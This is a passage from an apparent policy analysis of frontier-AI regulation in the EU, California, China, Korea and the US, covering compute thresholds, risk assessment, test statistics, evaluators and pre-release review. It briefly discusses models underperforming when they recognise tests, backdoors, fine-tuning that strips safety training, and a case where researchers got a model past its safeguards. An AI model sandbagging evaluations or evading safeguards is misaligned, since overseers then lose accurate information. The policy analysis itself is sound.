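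The grades are not yet firmly tied to specific measures. Sheehan and Singer explain that sector regulators are supposed to adapt the grading to their fields, so a health regulator might one day require independent testing at a level where a broadcasting regulator requires only records. In a China Central Television interview excerpted by China Daily, the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that regulators may use Framework 3.0 as a benchmark even though it is not mandatory. China Briefing says that stricter filing, assessment or licensing could follow for the higher grades, and advises companies to design products with a target grade in mind. Designing this way could make products safer, for example if a hospital had a doctor check every dose that its system recommends. But the grade would also fall if the doctor approved each dose within a second, even though the danger would hardly change.

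### Hard cases

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, is probably the most serious problem for compute triggers. The small model can pick up much of the large model's skill. Training a model with 8 × 10^9 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes only 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the EU trigger. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also count compute used to generate training data. But if the larger model from the earlier example generated 10^12 tokens of that data, at about two operations per active parameter for each token, this would add only 8 × 10^23 operations, and the total would still be far below the trigger.

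Legislators can explicitly cover distilled models. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. California's legislators chose to wait, acknowledging in the findings of SB 53 (in AGORA's copy) that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

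Compute at the time of use raises a similar difficulty. Many models solve harder problems when they can reason for longer or make many attempts. If the model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters made 10,000 attempts at a problem, each a million tokens long, it would use about 8 × 10^21 operations. None of this would count towards the EU or California trigger unless the developer used the results for more training. A developer could therefore stop training just below 10^25 operations and make up some of the difference later by using more computation for each answer. The Commission could still designate the model, but it would first need to find out how well the model performs with the extra computation.

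Someone other than the original developer may make an open-weight model dangerous. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's models for less than $200. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the worked example, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or 500,000 times less. California's definition also seems to exclude someone who makes such a modification, because it depends on how much compute that person used or intends to use.

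This is sensible for the thousands of people who adapt open models for harmless purposes. But it means only the original developer has a duty to consider stripped-down versions, and it must do so before publishing the weights.

An agent built from several models can also avoid a compute trigger. If a firm connects three models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, the total of 1.8 × 10^25 exceeds the EU figure, but no single model does. Korea's trigger refers to the cumulative compute of a *system*, so a regulator might be able to add the models together. Even then, a firm that rents models from other companies may not know how much compute went into them. Triggers based on use work better here, because an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk in the EU however many models it contains. Framework 3.0's grading would also take the agent's autonomy into account.

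Narrow biological models fall outside these duties for two reasons. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, well below every general trigger. It may also fall outside the definitions, since California requires "generality of output" and the EU's rules on general-purpose models require significant generality. A 2023 US executive order set a separate trigger of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 exceeds about twentyfold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A separate trigger makes sense because biological data can be dangerous in much smaller quantities than general text. But it would also cover much ordinary medical research, so the first duty it imposes should be light.

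Finally, a company may use its most capable model only internally. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. As described earlier, a developer preparing a model for sale in Europe has duties during training, but it is much less clear whether it has any for a model it never intends to sell. California's law covers such models because training triggers its duties, and large developers must summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally.

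### How many models the triggers cover

The European Commission says in an undated explanation that "a handful of companies" develop models with systemic risk, and that training a model at the EU trigger of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of dollars. A company can release several such models a year. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the trigger.

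*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). The paper also forecasts that each year will add more models than the one before, as chips improve and more companies can afford large training runs. By the end of 2028, a model just above the EU's 10^25 trigger may be far behind the frontier, but its developer would still have to assess it or persuade the Commission that it is an exception.

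They also considered a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Such a rule would adjust as training runs grow, without amendments, but a company would need to know how much compute its rivals had used to be sure whether it was covered. A fixed threshold with regular updates is easier to follow. The AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold without new legislation, while California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

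South Korea's trigger may not cover any models yet. When the law took effect, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported the government's view that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Either officials did not accept such estimates, or the extra criteria exclude models that meet the compute threshold.

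China's trigger is much broader. Companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the Cyberspace Administration by the end of 2025, and they registered another 48 services in March 2026, according to China Briefing. Because the trigger is based on public influence, the total doesn't show how many of the models could cause a catastrophe.

### Capability, company or compute

One objection to compute triggers is that they don't directly measure what models can do, which is what governments care about. ITIF, an American technology think tank, calls Korea's compute threshold blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) and prefers oversight based on performance. The objection grows stronger as training methods improve, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same capability.

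Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, and testing them properly is a large part of the work that a capability trigger is supposed to require. If only developers of dangerous models had to test for danger, careless developers could skip the tests and say they didn't know the rule applied to them. A capability trigger therefore works better as a second stage. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) similarly recommends compute as an initial filter for finding models that deserve closer examination.

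Governments could also regulate the company as a whole. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying duties to companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. The duties would then cover everything the company does, including internal use and small distilled models, and the company would gain nothing by keeping one training run just under a limit. However, a company that spends less may still produce a dangerous model, particularly as training gets cheaper.

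California's revenue test has a different gap, because a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing avoids the heavier duties even if it trains one of the largest models in the world. Spending would better identify such developers, although revenue is easier to find in a company's accounts.

Under SB 53, the Department of Technology's yearly review should favour definitions that companies can apply before they start training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are useful for comparing all the options. Compute is simple and can be estimated before training, but it is harder to verify because a developer can keep its token count secret and outside estimates can be wrong by a large factor. A regulator would therefore need access to records of chips and training time. Company spending can also be known in advance, but a conglomerate might dispute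 which of its costs count as AI research. Capability does worst on all three criteria, but it is the only one of these measures that would directly identify a small model with expert knowledge of weapons.

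## Risk assessment and the judgement that a risk is acceptable

Once a model meets the trigger for a duty, someone has to assess how dangerous it is and decide whether the danger is acceptable. These steps follow roughly the same order everywhere, but the EU, California and China divide them differently between companies and the state.

| Step | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | China's generative AI standard |
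|---|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Developer assesses four named risks and looks for others | Law defines catastrophic risk | Standard lists 31 risks |
| Build scenarios | Developer | No separate duty | No separate step |
| Test the model | Developer and, usually, outside evaluators | Developer, by its own methods | Company or outside tester, by a set procedure |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | Developer, in numbers or words | Developer, by its own methods | Share of sampled answers that pass |
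| Add safeguards | Developer | Developer | Company, from a list of measures |
| Estimate the remaining risk | Developer repeats the assessment | Developer reviews its safeguards | Company reassesses after important updates |
| Decide | Developer, against its own risk thresholds | Developer, against its own risk thresholds | Pass marks in the standard |

In the EU and California, each company chooses the risk threshold that its own model must stay below. China applies the same pass marks to every company, but they mostly concern chatbot output, such as illegal or discriminatory content, and have little to do with catastrophic risks.

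### From hazard to decision

The European Commission's code requires every company that signs it to assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, along with loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Each company must also look for other risks that its model might pose, from major accidents to damage to public mental health, using sources such as records of past incidents. Both the code and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk cover a model that could help someone with no training to produce a dangerous virus, but SB 53's definition does not cover mass manipulation.

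The developer then writes scenarios, which describe how the hazard could turn into harm. For example, a student who has never worked in a laboratory might use the model for months to plan experiments and work out why they failed. The scenario determines which tests are worth running. If the student's main difficulty is handling living cells, the developer will learn little about the danger from the model's score on a written virology exam.

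Testing has to establish both what the model can do without safeguards and how well its safeguards withstand someone trying to get round them. Under the code, testers therefore get access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They can use question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming (in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour) or uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. They must draw out at least as much capability from the model as the criminals in the scenario could, for example by giving it extra tools or more computation. According to the code, 20 working days are enough for most of these evaluations. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so testers must also use techniques that make deliberate underperformance less likely.

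The next step is to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The code accepts a probability, a score or a word such as "moderate". A simple numerical estimate of the extra attacks per year that the model would cause is

n × p × (u − 1) × (1 − s)

Here n is the number of people who attempt an attack each year, p is each person's chance of success without the model, u is the factor by which the model multiplies that chance, and s is the share of these people whom the safeguards stop from getting help.

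Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people attempt an attack each year and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The risk of a successful attack is then about 1 in 100 per year without the model. If the model doubles each person's chance, it adds another 1 in 100. Safeguards that stop 90% of these people from getting help cut the added risk to 1 in 1,000. To cut it to 1 in 10,000, the safeguards would have to stop 99%.

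The safeguards might include removing dangerous material from the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse, or opening access to vetted users first. The developer then estimates the remaining risk. This is the most fragile part of the calculation, because if somebody publishes a reliable way round the safeguards, s could fall from 0.99 to nearly zero in a day, making the added risk about a hundred times greater. The code therefore requires developers to consider how likely their safeguards are to become less effective.

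To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the developer compares the model with risk thresholds set in its safety framework. The code calls these "systemic risk tiers". They must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one tier must always be one that the model has not reached. The developer must also include a safety margin for the weaknesses of its tests. For instance, if a tier begins at a score of 70% on a test, the model scores 64%, and past tests have underestimated similar models by up to 10 points, the developer should probably treat the model as having reached the tier.

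If the risk is not acceptable, the company must keep the model off the market, and must also reduce the risk before it continues developing the model or using it internally.

The code also says that executives who run research or products should manage the risks their work creates, and that a board committee should oversee them. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, should monitor the process and must not run research or products. This separation makes sense because a head of product usually has a strong interest in releasing on time.

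The developer submits its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report. It explains why it considers the risk acceptable, under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the scores are based on. The developer must update the report if something undermines its reasoning, such as a serious incident, and generally every six months for its most capable models.

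A developer can follow a shorter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher on lightweight capability tests, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators. This saves a lot of work on minor variants, but it relies on lightweight tests to detect any new ability that matters.

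SB 53 leaves more to the company. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, and reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The company must follow its own framework, but the law doesn't specify which tests to run or what level of risk is acceptable. The company can loosen a threshold if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

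### China's test procedure

China's current national standard is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services that can influence public opinion. It is formally a recommendation, but it supports the filing process described earlier, so companies have good reason to meet it.

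The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

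A company first builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it should update at least once a month. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and 20 on each of the other 14. The company also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions that the model should refuse and one of questions that it should answer. Testers then draw random samples:

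| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
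| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test checks that a chatbot does not refuse too much, because one that refused everything would score perfectly on the previous test. It uses questions that a model should answer on sensitive subjects, including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by blocking every mention of them.

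The pass mark for answers applies to all 31 risks together, and this is a weakness. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains only the minimum of 20 on privacy, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. The model could fail all ten and still score 99%. A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this, though it would need larger samples.

Companies can also train a model on the questions used to assess it. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, and it doesn't appear to require different questions for the final assessment. A model trained on the same questions may do much worse on new ones. The EU code, by contrast, gives keeping test data out of training as an example of good method.

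The standard replaced a technical document from 2024, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The main numbers are the same in both, but the detailed test methods have moved to an appendix "for reference". The 2025 version adds regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and rules for models that run on a user's own device. It leaves out several things:

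- a requirement that services built on another company's foundation model use one that the company has filed with the authorities
- an assessment of whether supplies of chips and software are secure
- a rule that at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, sign an assessment that the company carries out itself
- a general instruction to watch for long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans, copy itself, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons

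The last omission matters most for catastrophic risk. The 2024 document had no test for these dangers either, but it told companies to pay attention to them. Officials may have thought the AI Safety Governance Framework was a better place to address them. A company can now meet the standard without finding out whether its model gives expert-level help with a weapon, although a few questions about weapons might come up under broader headings such as terrorism.

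The American editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, add that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### What a pass rate can establish

A test on a sample gives only an estimate of how the model would do on all the questions from which the sample came. If a model passes 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the 95% margin of error is

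1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 88% and 92%. This is precise enough for many purposes. A model with a true pass rate of 88% has only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% in one such sample. But a company that tested this model on 20 fresh samples and reported only the best result would have a roughly 40% chance of getting a pass. An inspector therefore needs to know how many times the company ran the test.

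A 90% pass rate also permits many failures. At that rate, if users asked 10 million questions like those in the bank, the model would give a million unacceptable answers. Most real questions are much more harmless than the test questions, so the actual number should be far lower, but the test cannot measure how much lower.

For catastrophic risks, a regulator would want to see no failures at all, but a model that passes every test may still fail in use. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of getting through 1,000 trials without failing is (1 − p)^1,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so a tester who has seen no failures in 1,000 trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. In general, n trials without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n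 with 95% confidence. The 30,000 trials mentioned earlier come from the same rule.

Neither calculation covers deliberate attack. Random sampling measures how often a model fails on a typical question, while an attacker looks for the questions on which it fails. Suppose only one in 100,000 versions of a dangerous request gets past the safeguards. A test with 1,000 random versions would almost certainly find nothing, but an attacker who can generate a million versions automatically would find about ten, and could then use them repeatedly or publish them. Red-teamers search for such weaknesses directly, but their results are harder to express as a rate because they depend on the testers' skill and how long they keep trying.

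The calculations also do not apply to uses that nobody sampled. A bank of single questions in Chinese and English, however large, provides no statistical evidence about conversations that last for hours or about an agent that can send email and spend money. That evidence can only come from testing the new use or monitoring it after release. The EU code requires developers to reassess a model when its uses or tools change materially.

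### Evidence from a laboratory

Biological risk is one of the few areas where researchers have compared the results of computer-based tests with what people can do in practice. Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this ability helps beginners in a real laboratory.

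The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common research virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

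The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

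This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so than the headline result suggests. Because few people in either group finished the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

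These figures can be used as u in the earlier formula, although success at a laboratory task is only a rough guide to success in an attack. With the same invented numbers and safeguards that stop 90% of people, a factor of 1.4 adds an annual risk of about 1 in 2,500, and a factor of 2.62 adds about 1 in 600. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would fall between the two, so even one of the largest and most careful studies of its kind does not establish whether the risk in this example is acceptable.

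The trial also left out steps in a real attack, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, that would probably make success even rarer. But the participants were beginners at using AI for this kind of work, and the models have improved greatly since. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial took two months to run and another six to publish, and by then better models were available. Governments that want this kind of evidence will have to pay for such trials regularly, or accept quicker and less realistic tests in between.

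### How companies apply their thresholds

Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with weapons that already exist in some form, and the company's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having reached it. The higher one concerns novel weapons, and in November 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it.

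The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. This is a serious problem for any system of thresholds. A company can see a threshold approaching and prepare its safeguards when each model is only slightly better than the last, but if ability jumps, the first model to reach the threshold may already be well past it. Testing at intervals during training, as the EU code requires, shortens the delay before anyone notices a jump, but it doesn't help much if the tests measure the wrong skill.

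Anthropic also has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, which could speed up development and leave less time to deal with problems. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, the company put its central estimate just below twofold and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

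METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the answer depends on whether the uncertainty is resolved in the developer's favour. Under a safety margin like the one in the EU code, a result this close to a limit would normally count as reaching it. That seems right for an early warning, since a false alarm does much less harm than a missed warning.

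### Developers, governments and outside evaluators

Developers are in the best position to test their own models because they have full access, know how they trained the model and can start before it is finished. But they lose money if the result delays a release, and they can decide how much of their uncertainty to disclose to the public, as the August report shows.

Government testers do not have this commercial interest, and they can use secret information about weapons that a company should not have. Their main limit is staff. A unit as small as the AI Office's can check a few important claims but cannot repeat every company's tests. China avoids much of this problem by writing the test and letting companies run it. This works for counting unacceptable answers but would be much harder for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

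Outside evaluators can add expertise and independence. The code requires developers to use them before release, unless the model qualifies for the shorter route or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. A developer that cannot find any must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators may not depend on the developer financially or take direction from it. After release, the developer must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, and it generally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days.

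Some companies now let evaluators work inside their offices. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, though the company can require redactions.

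OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

The first big test of the redaction rules came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table describing the evidence it could and could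 not discuss.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing, but withholding them also protects commercially valuable information. Readers cannot tell which consideration mattered more for any particular redaction. They have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the company from repeating the tests, and Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

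Even so, the public knows only because of this arrangement that Anthropic's private estimate was less certain than its public one. A regulator could do more with the same evidence. Under the EU code, a developer must give the AI Office its Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Officials could therefore check the company's reasoning against evidence too sensitive to publish, if the report includes that evidence and the Office has enough experts to read it.

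## Review before release, from registration to licensing

The AI Office reads a developer's Model Report, but the developer decides whether to release the model. Other governments test models before release, restrict who may use them, or have the power to refuse a release. The table ranks these arrangements in five levels, from the least state power to the most.

| Degree | Who can stop the release | Evidence | Time | Example |
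|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Only the developer | Basic facts about the model | No waiting period | EU, for the largest general-purpose models |
| Filing | In some systems, the authority | Documents, sometimes tests | Varies, sometimes no limit | China, for public generative AI services |
| Voluntary testing | Only the developer | Tests by a state body | As the two sides agree | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI |
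| Conditional approval | The authority, if the developer rejects its conditions | Tests, plus details of safeguards and customers | Varies | Mythos 5 in late June 2026, for selected US organisations |
| Licensing | The authority | An application in which the developer must prove its case | Usually a set deadline | New medicines |

A system's official name is not a reliable guide to its place in the table. The time limit also matters, because an authority with no deadline can block a product by delaying its decision indefinitely.

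### Notification in the EU

A company that notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk can release it without waiting for an answer. If the Commission rejects the company's claim that the model is an exception, the extra duties apply, but the company can still put the model on sale. Its Model Report is generally due by the time the model reaches the market, so officials may first see the full safety case on the day customers first use the model. Any power to restrict or recall the model applies only after release.

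The EU is stricter about some products that contain AI. Under its medical device law, for example, software that helps doctors read X-rays usually needs a certificate from an independent body before anyone can sell it. A general-purpose model needs no such certificate, even if it poses a systemic risk.

### Filing in China

A Chinese company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public starts with the security assessment described in the last section. It then sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration its assessment report, user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and bank of test questions. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If satisfied, it passes the application to the national office for a second review. The national office then publishes the service's name and filing number. A company that builds a service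 on another company's filed model can use a shorter registration with the provincial office.

No regulation sets a deadline for this process. Chinese lawyers and filing agents commonly quote three to six months.

The Cyberspace Administration had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later, so about 400 passed in 2025. The rate was higher still in March 2026, with 48 filings that month. The filing requirement has not stopped Chinese companies from launching large numbers of chatbots. But the lists include only services that passed. The authorities do not publish how many applications they rejected or how many companies gave up, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate.

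In China, companies wait for clearance before opening an AI service to the public, although the written rules resemble notification. The 2023 Interim Measures refer companies to an earlier regulation on algorithms, which requires them to file within ten working days after starting a service and gives the authority 30 working days to record a complete set of documents. Yet Baidu, which presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first group of services cleared the process. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, concludes that registration has turned into licensing and that the Chinese government now has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

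For public services, that is a fair description, though the veto rests mainly on evidence about what a chatbot says.

Chinese scholars have proposed an open licensing system instead. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023) is a translation of their draft, which has no legal force. The draft would create a "negative list" of risky AI products and require a permit to develop or provide them, while everything else would only need filing. The authority would have 10 working days to do a first check of the application and 45 days to decide, which it could extend once by 10 days. It would have to explain a refusal in writing. In this respect, a company might be better off applying for a permit under the draft than filing under the current system, which sets no deadline and doesn't guarantee reasons.

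### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI test models before release if the developer lets them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. In the weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

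Such agreements are weak because a developer can decline the tests or release the model despite a bad result. At the start of 2026, the American government had no other formal way to review a frontier model.

### The United States in 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and gave it only to selected partners so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Officials began to discuss reviewing such models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug", according to the law and policy journal Just Security. President Trump was due to sign an executive order in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation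 and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

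The 30 days therefore come before the early release to partners, and the public launch may be later still. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was harmless in cyber terms would not qualify. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for new models.

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality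 in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government has not published its own technical case.

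Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He said in a public post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

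OpenAI had meanwhile planned a broad launch of its GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it released them on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and told the government who was taking part. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this kind of process permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company accepted the limits as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

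The government then began deciding which companies got early access to new frontier models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under freedom of information law and then sued, as *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains. In September the two sides agreed on which documents the request covered, but on 30 October the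 government refused to release any of them. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the official index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October. He had already given his reasons in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but argues that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 also works as a threat to other developers. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks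 after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

This view extends beyond the administration's usual opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, called the programme an involuntary preapproval system while GPT-5.6 was still under restriction.

The order's disclaimer supports the other side, but less than it appears to, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department used export control powers instead. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Export law is supposed to govern only foreigners' access, but if a company cannot tell its foreign users from its American ones, a ban on serving foreigners effectively bans it from serving anyone.

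Conner is right about the pressure on developers, but "licensing" is not quite the right word, because as far as outsiders can tell, no rule requires a developer to wait for approval. Anthropic released Fable 5 without needing permission, and the model was withdrawn three days later, while OpenAI complied with a request. The system is closest to conditional approval, backed by the threat of sudden withdrawal. In some ways this is worse for developers than licensing, because licence applicants usually know the standard, the deadline and how to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly calls the system arbitrary and "post-hoc".

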